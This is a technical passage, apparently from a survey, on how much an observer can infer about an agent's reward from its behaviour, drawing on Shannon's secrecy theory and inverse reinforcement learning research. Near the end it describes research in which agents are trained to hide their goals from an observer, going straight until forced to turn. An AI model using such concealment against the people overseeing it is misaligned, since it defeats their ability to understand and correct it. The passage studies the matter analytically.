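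Rolland and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. They call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on the agent's actions or anything else. If the environment contains such a variable, observing any number of experts won't identify the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment. Suppose the two rooms have weather. Rain may raise or lower the robot's reward, but the robot can't affect the weather, so its presses are the same either way. An experimenter can help with the chessboard robot by adding a square for it to rest on, but has no similar remedy here, because they can't give the robot control over the weather.

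Most real environments contain something like weather, so complete identification is often impossible, but an observer may not need it to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from two experts give optimal behaviour in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing new about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind, which the agent cannot affect, pushes the agent around. The inferred reward never matched the true one. But after four experts, each with a different wind pattern, further experts added nothing, and the inferred reward gave the optimal policy under wind patterns that none of the experts had faced.

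Rolland and colleagues obtained a similar result for an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Observations of two firms with different amounts of variation were not enough to determine the reward, but they were enough to predict the behaviour of a third firm. With the added assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the same observations determined all three weights exactly. An observer can therefore make up for an exogenous variable, such as productivity, by assuming the correct form for the reward.

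The choice of environment can matter more than the amount of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments, A and B. A learner taught only in A infers a reward that works in both, but one taught only in B is left with an ambiguity that can cause failure in A.

### Rewards that agree in every task

An optimal agent reveals less than a softmax agent because it shows only which action is best. One of the two reasons Amin and Singh give for why its reward stays uncertain is experimental unidentifiability, which is ambiguity that a different environment could remove. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true, because an agent that likes y will go there when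 x is far enough away.

Representational unidentifiability is ambiguity that remains whatever environments the agent is observed in. For an optimal agent, the scale and zero point of its reward are ambiguous in this way. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or cents, and treat rewards that differ only in scale and zero point as the same.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) removes the ambiguity of scale by adding a known reward for each task to the agent's hidden reward. In its driving example, the task reward might be for parking the car, and the hidden reward covers the principles of good driving that apply to every task. Without a known reward, the robot on the tiled floor takes the same route whether its favourite tile is worth 1 or 2. If another tile at the same distance carries a known reward of 1.5, the robot's choice shows which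 value is correct.

Amin and colleagues call two hidden rewards equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every task, and prove that this happens only when they differ by a constant. A constant makes no difference because every policy collects it equally. If two hidden rewards θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, a task with reward −θ′ can separate them. An agent with hidden reward θ′ then gets a total of zero in every state, so it is indifferent between all policies. An agent with hidden reward θ gets a total of θ − θ′, which is higher in some state j than in some state i. If the task lets an agent in i either stay there or move permanently to j, the agent with θ must move, while the agent with θ′ may do either.

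### Seven tasks for 105 bits

Amin and colleagues show how quickly an observer who can set the tasks can find the hidden reward. In an example with 16 states, one of them, the reference state, has its reward fixed at zero, which removes the constant. Each of the other 15 has an unknown reward between −1 and 1. From each of these 15 states, the agent can either stay forever or move to the reference state and remain there. Only the task reward R changes from task to task.

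An agent in state s stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative, so each choice shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s). The observer starts in the middle of the range and halves it each time. Suppose θ(s) is 0.3:

1. With R(s) = 0 the agent stays, so θ(s) is between 0 and 1.
2. With R(s) = −0.5 it leaves, so θ(s) is between 0 and 0.5.
3. With R(s) = −0.25 it stays, so θ(s) is between 0.25 and 0.5.

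After seven tasks the range is 2/128 wide, and its midpoint is within 0.008 of the true value. To reach an accuracy of ε, the observer needs on the order of log(1/ε) tasks.

The search runs in all 15 states at once, and the number of tasks it needs matches Shannon's formula exactly. Dividing each state's range into 128 equally likely steps gives 7 bits per state, or 105 bits in total. Each task reveals one bit per state, or 15 bits, so the formula gives 105/15 = 7 tasks. The number of states does not change this result, because each extra state adds 7 bits to the hidden reward and 1 bit to what every task reveals.

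In a single environment, the robot soon repeated itself and the leakage fell to zero. Here the observer sets each question so that both answers are equally likely, which keeps the leakage at its maximum until the search ends. However, each task requires many observations. To see what the agent does in all 15 states, the observer has to start it in each of them, so the seven tasks take 105 choices, at one bit each.

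The method in Amin and Singh's earlier paper doesn't need task rewards. The observer first finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between pairs of states. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The observer adjusts the odds by the same halving method. For d states this takes on the order of log(d/ε) environments, and the tournament accounts for the extra log d.

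Cao and colleagues point out that their result typically needs only two environments. Finding a softmax agent's reward still takes many observations, however, because estimating its action probabilities to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² observations, or about 16,000 for an accuracy of 1/128.

### When someone else sets the tasks

An observer often has no say in which tasks come up, and Amin and colleagues assume that the sequence may be as unhelpful as possible. The same task could then repeat forever, so no number of observations is guaranteed to identify the reward. But when a task repeats, the learner can copy the behaviour it saw the first time, so not knowing the reward does no harm.

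Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes. In each task the learner proposes a policy. If the policy is more than ε worse than the best one under the demonstrator's hidden reward, the learner has made a mistake, and the demonstrator shows it what to do. Tasks the learner already handles well don't add to the count, however many there are, but each mistake gives the learner new information about the reward.

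The learner treats each possible reward as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each unknown number. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward still possible, and works as follows:

1. Act as though the reward at the centre of the ellipsoid were true.
2. After a mistake, compare the demonstrator's policy with the learner's own. The demonstrator's is better under the true reward, but the learner's is at least as good under the central one.
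3. Discard every reward that favours the learner's policy more than the central reward does. This removes half of the ellipsoid.
4. Draw the smallest new ellipsoid around the remaining half.

Each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), but the volume cannot fall below a fixed minimum, because the learner never discards a reward within ε/2 of the true one. Amin and colleagues conclude that the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is on the order of d² log(d/ε).

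They also prove that any learner can be forced to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Nature tests one unknown number at a time, always at the middle of its remaining range, so the learner can only guess. With 15 states at 7 bits each, there are 105 tests, each with an even chance of error, so the learner makes about 52 mistakes on average, half the number of bits in the hidden reward.

For the same 15 states and an accuracy of 1/64, the ellipsoid method guarantees at most about 3,300 mistakes. Most of the gap comes from the fourth step. Cutting the ellipsoid in half gains one bit, but the new ellipsoid includes so much discarded space that the guaranteed net gain is only 0.045 bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could keep the exact region of possible rewards and act on the reward at its centre of gravity. By a standard result in geometry, each mistake would then remove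 at least 37% of the region's volume, which limits the mistakes to about 180.

If the demonstrator shows single trajectories instead of whole policies, the bound grows by a factor on the order of 1/ε², because the learner has to average over chance events. As a partial converse, Amin and colleagues also prove that if no possible task could cause the learner another mistake, its central reward is within ε of the true one. The learner doesn't choose the tasks, so it can reach that point only if the right ones happen to come up.

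### Several imperfect demonstrators

Another way to get more varied data is to watch several demonstrators with the same reward in one environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* allows all of them to be suboptimal, but assumes that the observer knows a limit on how far each falls short of optimal. The observer rules out every reward under which any demonstrator would exceed its limit, and keeps the rest. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the remaining set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator spends enough of its time, relative to its permitted shortfall, on actions that no earlier demonstrator took.

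The main finding is that demonstrators can jointly reveal what an optimal one would do even if each is poor, provided that they are good at different things. In one experiment, a 20-by-20 grid had 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward. This gap fell from 0.39 with one demonstrator to 0.04 with 20. With a standard method that fits one reward to all the data, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.55. The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. As demonstrators were added, the share of comparisons in which the model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one rose from 64% to 75%.

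The result depends on the observer setting each demonstrator's limit correctly, because the method may discard the true reward if the limit is too low, and the demonstrator rules out very little if it is too high. Adding demonstrators also cannot replace changing the environment, because constant rewards and shaped versions of the true reward pass every test.

### Choosing what to watch

The seven-task search depends on using earlier answers to choose each task. If the observer instead set the task rewards at random between −1 and 1, most of them would fall outside the range where the state's reward could still lie, and would reveal nothing. Narrowing that range to the same width of 2/128 on average would take 254 tasks.

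If the observer can choose only among given environments, a reasonable rule is to pick the one with the greatest expected leakage. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to a softmax agent whose starting state the observer chooses. On two kinds of grid, the rule reduced the remaining uncertainty about the reward faster than choosing starting states at random.

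They also show why choosing the state where the agent's action is hardest to predict can fail. One of their grids contains a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All five actions there are equally pointless, so the agent picks among them at random, and the entropy of its action is at the maximum of 2.3 bits. Knowing the reward would not reduce that entropy, so the leakage is zero. An earlier method that chose states only by the entropy of the action kept selecting the jail for demonstrations and gained no information about the reward.

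The best query also depends on what the observer wants. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a learner knows which of two actions is better, it can act correctly without finding out how much better. An observer who wants to understand the agent's motives still has reason to ask about the size of the difference.

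Several experiments measure how much an observer gains by choosing the environments. Amin and Singh simulated a ten-by-ten maze with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. An observer who could move the walls chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, whatever the agent did. After 25 mazes, the largest error for any square was 0.27. The better of two methods that drew mazes at random had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, which the observer who chose them had reached after 16. With any single maze, the error stayed above 5. In a similar simulation, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used adaptively chosen mazes to recover the positions of all three goal squares and most of the squares that the agent was avoiding.

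In November 2026, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues) gave the first guarantee on how much data such a method needs. It studies a softmax agent of Cao and colleagues' type in a fixed list of environments. The observer first goes through the whole list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add most to what is already known. The loss is how much true reward an agent would lose by following the estimate in the worst environment on the list. After the first phase, this loss falls roughly as 1/n for n demonstrations, however long the list is. If the observer instead keeps taking environments in turn, the analysis guarantees only a loss proportional to the length of the list divided by n.

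In a test with 100 random mazes, an observer who chose the mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one who took them in turn did with 100. Some of the most useful mazes had no reachable goal. A softmax agent in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

Choosing environments helps less when they are alike. Villin and colleagues found no advantage in choosing when every environment revealed the same things about the reward, and only a small one when all of them differed to a similar degree. Even with a choice of environments, a noisy agent's reward takes longer to find than an optimal agent's. The loss in their guarantee depends on the square of the error in the reward, so a loss that shrinks as 1/n corresponds to an error that shrinks as 1/√n, the same slow rate as in a single environment. If no environment on the list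 reveals some part of the reward, that part stays unknown, and the estimate may fail in an environment where it matters.

### What the observer has to know and control

All these results assume that the observer knows where each action leads. Rolland and colleagues show that estimating these transition probabilities to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, and that the estimates must pass their test by a margin, because a small error can change the rank of a matrix.

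The observer also needs different environments. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but cannot make a mouse jump from one corner to another, which the search over unrestricted environments would require. Nobody can rerun an economy with different rules, but Rolland and colleagues suggest that an economy changes enough on its own to provide several environments, if people adapt to the changes and keep the same preferences.

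The agent's preferences may change between tasks, and the fastest methods are the most vulnerable to such changes. Suppose the state worth 0.3 was worth slightly less than zero during the first task only. The agent leaves, so the observer rules out every positive value. The agent then stays in all six remaining tasks, and the search ends just below zero, with an apparent accuracy of 0.008 and an actual error of 0.3. The only sign of the error is that the agent made the same choice in the last six tasks.

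A single slip by the agent has the same effect as a change in its reward. If the agent makes the wrong choice one time in ten, the search goes wrong in about half of the states. The observer can correct for random slips by repeating each task, which requires more data, but repetition does not help with a consistent bias. An agent that overvalues staying put by 0.2 makes exactly the same choices in these tasks as an unbiased agent whose 15 rewards are all 0.2 higher. Only an observer who already knows the planner can tell the two apart.

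## An agent whose rationality is unknown: when the cipher itself is part of the secret

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, meaning every possible transformation of the message and the probability of each key. He gave two answers to the objection that cryptanalysts often don't know what type of cipher they face. The assumption is prudent, because a sender has to expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. It is also less restrictive than it seems, because a cryptanalyst who doesn't know the type of cipher can treat the type as part of the key. If the cipher might be a substitution cipher, one that shuffles the positions of letters or one that shifts letters by a repeating pattern, the first part of the key specifies which of the three it is.

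An observer who doesn't know an agent's planner could try the same remedy, and count the planner as part of what is hidden.

### What the remedy costs

For ciphers the remedy is cheap. Suppose type i has probability pᵢ, and a given length of ciphertext would leave an uncertainty of Hᵢ if the cryptanalyst knew that type i was in use. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* includes a proof that the uncertainty H without that knowledge satisfies

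Σ pᵢHᵢ ≤ H ≤ Σ pᵢHᵢ − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The last term is the entropy of the choice of type. For three equally likely types it is 1.6 bits, which is equivalent to half a letter of English at 3.2 bits per letter. Even a million types would add only 20 bits, or about six letters.

The same inequality holds for planners. If the observer of the diner with 1,024 possible sets of tastes also thinks four levels of accuracy are equally likely, the hidden setting grows from 10 bits to 12. At 0.53 bits per choice, the observer needs to see about four more meals.

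Now suppose the observer's only doubt is whether the diner picks the preferred dish 90% of the time or the other dish 90% of the time, and that for every set of tastes on the list, the exact opposite is also on the list. The doubt adds one bit, and according to the formula, 21 choices should be enough to learn all 11 bits. But a diner who usually picks what they like behaves exactly like a diner with the opposite tastes who usually picks what they dislike. The observer can therefore learn only 10 of the 11 bits. They can't learn whether the diner likes or dislikes the food, and the uncertainty stays at Shannon's upper limit however many choices they see.

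Shannon also considered a cipher of a completely unknown type, such as one used by Martian invaders, and thought the prior probabilities would then be too uncertain to mean anything. We know more about human planners than about Martian ciphers, but nobody has a complete list of possible human planners.

### Any reward fits under some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer with no list. They assume the observer knows the agent's entire policy π, which gives one action for each state. A pair (p, R) of planner and reward is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy under some planner. This holds because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward.

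The data fall far short in the 16-cell grid, which has 2³² policies and, at 8 bits per cell, 2¹²⁸ reward functions. An unrestricted planner can assign any policy to each reward function, so specifying one planner takes 32 × 2¹²⁸ bits, or about 10⁴⁰. The robot's policy supplies at most 32 bits. Watching the robot in another environment supplies at most 32 more, but an unrestricted planner can assign policies differently there, which adds another 10⁴⁰ or so unknown bits.

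If all these planners are equally likely, observing the policy gives no information about the reward, because every reward is equally likely to produce any given policy. Shannon called this condition perfect secrecy. In his example, the message is "yes" or "no" and the sender transmits 0 or 1, using one of two equally likely keys. Under one key 0 means yes, and under the other it means no, so an enemy who intercepts a 0 learns nothing about the message.

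Someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf can't find a policy that is safe under every reward function either. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by adapting a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

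### Three simple explanations

Some planners are more plausible than others, and a natural way to account for this is to prefer simple explanations. Simplicity is usually measured by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A simplicity prior gives each pair of planner and reward function a weight proportional to 2^(−K).

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that are compatible with any policy π and almost as simple as any compatible pair can be:

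- a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

The agent therefore wants nothing, wants to do exactly what it does, or hates what it does and always picks the option it hates most.

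These three pairs are simple because each can be built from the simplest compatible pair. Applying that pair's planner to its reward produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. If those lines take at most c bits, each of the three is within c bits of the minimum. The prior therefore gives each one at least 2^(−c) times the weight of any other compatible pair, and no observation changes that ratio, because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. The value of c depends on the programming language. The result applies only to languages in which these operations are short, because a contrived language could encode the true pair as a single 0.

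This bound keeps the prior from ruling out the three pairs, but it doesn't show that the prior makes them more probable than the true pair. For that, the true pair has to be much more complex than the simplest one. If it were 1,000 bits longer and c were 100, each of the three would have at least 2⁹⁰⁰ times its prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much more complex. A true account of a person has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are rational, and may answer differently if the questions come in a different order. Any particular judgement about what counts as a bias therefore seems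 to contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

The conjecture may be wrong, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by applying their real planner to their real reward. Each of the three pairs would then contain the true pair inside π and be slightly longer than it. The complexity of human biases is no evidence against this, because it makes the behaviour complicated too. Physics has a similar puzzle. A list of every event in history, relabelled as a law of nature, fits the data perfectly, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

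Defenders of the conjecture can answer that the true pair generates the behaviour and also specifies which parts of it are mistakes. The pair must therefore be longer than a program for the behaviour alone, unless some short program can identify the mistakes from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a program, but nobody has found a short program for human behaviour either, so the failure to find one is weak evidence, and the conjecture remains open.

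### A pair and its sign-flipped twin

A second result does not depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that first reverses the sign of the reward and then applies p. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If the true pair describes an agent that pursues R fairly well, its twin describes an agent that wants the exact opposite and nearly always fails to get it. The twin's description needs only two extra minus signs, so its complexity is within c bits of the original's, whether or not the original is the simplest pair.

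In terms of information, the two pairs give every possible record of behaviour x the same probability:

P(x | p, R) = P(x | −p, −R).

By Bayes' rule, the odds between the twins are the same after any observation as before it, so an action gives no information about which twin is real. If the observer starts with even odds, one bit of uncertainty remains however many actions they observe. With a simplicity prior, the odds are never more extreme than 2^c to one, and they may favour the wrong twin. For Shannon's practical ciphers, only extreme errors in the prior probabilities matter much, but between twins even a small error in the prior is permanent.

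Changing the environment, which separated a reward from its shaped versions, does not help here. A planner for many environments takes the environment E as a second input, and if we define (−p)(E, R) = p(E, −R), the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) in every environment.

This one bit matters more than many of the 96 or more that an optimal robot on the grid never reveals, because it reverses every preference, while many of the others concern details that rarely affect what anyone should do. The comparison with physics also fails here. Two theories that differ by a double negation predict the same events, so a physicist who wants predictions can use either. Twins also predict the same behaviour, but someone trying to help the agent would do opposite things depending on which twin they used.

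### Other measures of simplicity, and a look inside

Program length may be the wrong measure, but counting running time as well does not necessarily rule out the three explanations. The second is slow to run, because the planner has to run π once for every action it compares. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that also count running time. The planner that ignores its reward is as fast as π, so neither measure penalises it. The other two explanations remain viable if the planner can read the program that computes the reward, because it can then recognise a reward built from π and run π only once.

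Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This rules out all three explanations, but not a mixture in which the planner ignores the reward in half of the states and maximises obedience to π in the rest. None of these measures distinguishes between twins, because reversing a sign takes almost no time and barely changes the length of either part.

An observer who could see how the agent reaches its decisions would have more evidence about its reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in. Two rewards that are exact negatives of each other in this hand could explain her choice. She may want to win money and have judged Bob's cards by the odds, or she may want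 to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged his cards by his confidence.

If Alice were a program, her code could show which story is true. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above half, while in the other she estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in if it is below half. But the observer would have to know that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning actually represents it, and a brain has no such labels. Watching Alice play when she knew Bob's cards would also distinguish the two stories, because they differ in what she believes. It would not distinguish either story from its twin, in which she always chooses the action she thinks is worse.

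### Assumptions that settle the sign

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student merely makes random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who blames a preference for short-term rewards may conclude the student enjoys writing through the night.

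They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They acknowledge that the sign-flipped twin also satisfies this assumption, so they add one of two further assumptions.

One assumption is that the person is close to optimal. This eliminates the twin, which is about as far from optimal as possible, but it can misjudge smaller departures from optimality. For the agent in the previous case that overvalued staying put by 0.2, a method that prefers near-optimal planners would infer an unbiased agent with higher rewards.

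Alternatively, the observer may know the reward in some tasks and use them to learn the planner. Suppose the observer knows which dish the diner prefers at three meals, and the diner picks it every time. Each choice multiplies the odds against a diner who usually picks the disliked dish by nine, so after three meals they are 729 to one. Known rewards would also reveal the 0.2 bias. Once the planner is identified, the reward in other tasks is again a key of ordinary size, and Shannon's remedy works.

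Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards works only if the planner is the same in the tasks with unknown rewards, and Shah and colleagues think that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The observer must also learn the known rewards from something other than behaviour. Similarly, if a cipher either leaves 0s and 1s alone or swaps them, a cryptanalyst can recover the text only by already knowing which digit is more common in the original language.

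Shah and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated agents moving around a grid. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping and some looked only a few steps ahead. A neural network modelled the unknown planner. Learning the planner sometimes inferred better rewards than assuming the wrong one, but replacing an exact planning calculation with a network lost more accuracy than the learning gained. This loss came from the 2019 method rather than from a lack of information in the data.

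Economists also fix one unknown to recover another. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour depends on a discount factor, a reward and the agent's beliefs about what its actions will cause, but it does not determine all three without further restrictions. If the reward is known, as for a server who earns 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, an economist can recover the beliefs, given some assumptions about their form. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also treats the agent's model of the world as hidden. It aims to find which actions an agent might take in a new situation, given every world model that fits its past behaviour.

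In *Learning human preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for how many such assumptions an observer of people would need. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples are enough, such as "this is a case of anchoring, and anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". Once an algorithm has a rough definition of a preference, it can learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. Without the labels, those texts are only more behaviour, and should not be taken literally, like a dishonest politician's speech. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong thinks that anchoring is formally closer to a taste than to many other biases. The label about weak rationality would settle the sign of the reward in either case, but it is uncertain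 how many more labels the details would require.

A comment on the post proposes a second source of data, the actions that people approve of. People seem to discount the future more in what they do than in what they endorse, so comparing the two might expose the bias. The comparison can show that actions and approvals differ, but not which better reflects the reward. It also can't determine the reward's sign, because reversing the reward, along with how actions and approvals respond to it, leaves all the data unchanged.

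An observer could also accept the ambiguity and plan for the least favourable reward in the feasible set, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This is sensible when the remaining rewards mostly agree. If the set contains both R and −R, any gain under one is an equal loss under the other, so the cautious choice is a policy that scores zero on both. Planning for the worst case therefore helps only if the observer first rules out −R by assumption.

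### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

The planner that an observer assumes is never exactly right, and Skalse and Abate show that even a small error in its discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, by how differently the rewards rank policies. If the observer's discount factor is wrong at all, the error in the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds for optimal agents, softmax agents and agents that gain from keeping their choices random, in any environment where actions make a difference.

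The two rooms show how this happens. An optimal robot with a discount factor of 0.9 likes being in B, so it goes there and stays. An observer who believes the factor is 0.91 might infer these rewards:

| Room and button | Inferred reward |
|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 |
| A, switch | −182 |
| B, stay | 19 |
| B, switch | 201 |

At a discount factor of 0.91, the inferred reward fits the observed behaviour, because staying in B forever is worth 211 and leaving is worth 210. At the true factor of 0.9, staying is worth 190 and leaving is worth 201. A second robot that followed the inferred reward with the correct discount factor would leave B for good.

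An observer would probably not pick such an odd reward, but Skalse and Abate show that a better rule for choosing among the rewards that fit can at best halve the worst possible error, by choosing one in the middle of the set. Restricting the form of the reward can help more. If the observer of a softmax robot knows that its reward depends only on the room, mistaking 0.9 for 0.91 changes the inferred reward for being in B from 1 to 0.99.

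Skalse and Abate also consider small errors of any kind in the predicted behaviour. They prove that if a planner's behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, such errors can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Their proof uses agents that are almost indifferent. A diner who picks fish 50.1% of the time and one who picks it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred preference. The result is less worrying for agents that clearly care about the outcome.

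*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) reports a similarly mixed result. A small bias designed for the purpose can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. But under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They checked this in control tasks with simulated and human data. Better models of people are therefore worth having, though an observer needs some reason to think that the assumptions hold.

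### Irrationality that reveals more

An irrational agent's choices can still reveal its preferences if the observer knows how the agent is irrational. For example, if the observer knows that the contrary diner picks the disliked dish 90% of the time, each choice gives 0.53 bits of information, as much as a choice by the diner who picks the preferred dish 90% of the time. With some known biases, an agent's choices reveal even more than perfectly rational choices would.

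Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, illustrate this with a driver who may or may not care strongly about speed. A rational driver merges and stays in lane either way, so the manoeuvre reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they care strongly about speed and stays in lane otherwise. If the two preferences are equally likely, the short-sighted driver's choice reveals the full bit of information about which one they hold.

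When the observer knows the planner, and the planner produces exactly one policy for each reward, the whole policy reveals H(policy) bits about the reward. A bias therefore helps the observer if it makes behaviour vary more from one reward to another. Random errors can help too, because their frequency depends on how much is at stake. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a biased agent's behaviour reveals as much as possible.

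To find out how common this is, they simulated agents in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 reward functions, or 6 bits. They compared a rational agent with eight kinds of irrational one, at many strengths of each bias. The observer knew the planner exactly and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule after watching 3, 15 or 30 steps.

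With enough data, seven of the eight kinds of irrational agent, each at its best setting, left less uncertainty than the rational agent. The exception was an agent that weighed gains and losses unevenly. After 30 steps, the most informative agent was an optimist that overestimated the chance of good outcomes. An agent that treated all possible results of an action as almost equally likely was second, and a softmax agent with β = 10 was third.

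Most of these families include the rational agent as a limiting case, so their best setting should make inference at least about as easy as rationality does. In the simulations it made inference easier, and Chan and colleagues found similar results in a small grid world and a driving simulator. Many other settings made inference harder, particularly the extreme ones. People's optimism is not tuned to be as informative as possible, so the result gives no reason to expect human biases to help on balance.

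The benefit also depends on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues score an observer by −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true reward. When the observer's model of the planner is correct, the average score equals the remaining uncertainty, but a wrong model can push the score above the uncertainty the observer started with. Suppose a diner has one of two equally likely tastes, so the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and the observer assumes that the diner is right 90% of the time when the real figure is 60%. After one meal the average score is 1.42 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit the observer would have scored without watching.

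In the simulations, treating a systematically biased agent as one that made random errors could also be worse than making no inference. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but got its strength wrong still did better than one who assumed random errors.

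## An agent that advertises or hides its goal

Someone who sends an enciphered message wants to hide it from everyone but the recipient, whereas the agents in the earlier cases acted as though nobody were watching. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) distinguishes three settings. In the keyhole setting the agent ignores the observer, in the intended setting it helps the observer recognise its goal, and in the adversarial setting it tries to conceal the goal. The agent's motive changes how many bits each action reveals about the goal, but not how many bits are needed to specify it.

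### One bit and three motives

A room has five rows of five tiles. An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and heads for either the top left or the top right corner. The two are equally likely, so the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Each corner is six moves away, four up and two sideways, and the agent can make these moves in any order without losing time.

When going up and going sideways are equally good, an agent that ignores the observer chooses between them with equal probability. An agent that advertises its goal goes sideways at once, while one that hides it goes up until it reaches the far wall and has to turn. The table gives the average number of bits each move leaks about the goal.

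| Move | Ignores the observer | Wants to be understood | Wants to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent reveals exactly 1 bit in total and arrives on time. The observer knows the goal after one move by the helpful agent, after 1.9 moves on average by the indifferent one, and after five by the secretive one.

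Shannon's formula gives the same answer for the helpful agent and the secretive one. Anyone who knows either agent's goal can predict its every move, so D is 2 bits per move and H(R)/D is half a move. But the secretive agent's first four moves are the same under both goals, so the observer can't use them to identify its goal. Hellman found that random ciphers are close to the worst a sender can use, and an agent that chooses its own route is like a sender who can pick a better cipher.

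Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents with each of these motives by having them maximize

E[reward] + β I(action; goal | state).

The second term is the leakage per action, weighted by β. A positive β rewards the agent for signalling its goal, a negative β rewards it for hiding the goal, and at zero the agent ignores the observer. The entropy of the goal does not appear because the agent's behaviour cannot affect it, as Strouse and colleagues note. They used a five-by-five grid with the same two corners as goals. Their agents learned the strategies in the table, and the indifferent agent mixed the other two. A second agent, which had to work out the right corner by watching the first, took about 30% longer to reach it when the first agent was hiding its goal than when it was sharing it.

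### Demonstrating in order to teach

A teacher can communicate a reward in fewer actions than H(R)/D. The derivation of that minimum assumes that the reward doesn't affect where the agent starts, but a teacher chooses which situations to demonstrate based on the reward. An observer who set the tasks needed seven to locate a reward of 0.3 within a range 1/64 wide. A teacher who already knows the reward needs only two. In the first, the agent stays only if the reward is above 19/64, and it stays. In the second, the threshold is 20/64, and it leaves. Two yes-or-no answers carry at most 2 bits, so most of the 7 bits must come from the teacher's choice of tasks.

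Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches an optimal agent's policy in one environment. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method has four steps:

1. Write down Ng and Russell's inequalities for the policy, each of which compares an optimal action in some state with an alternative.
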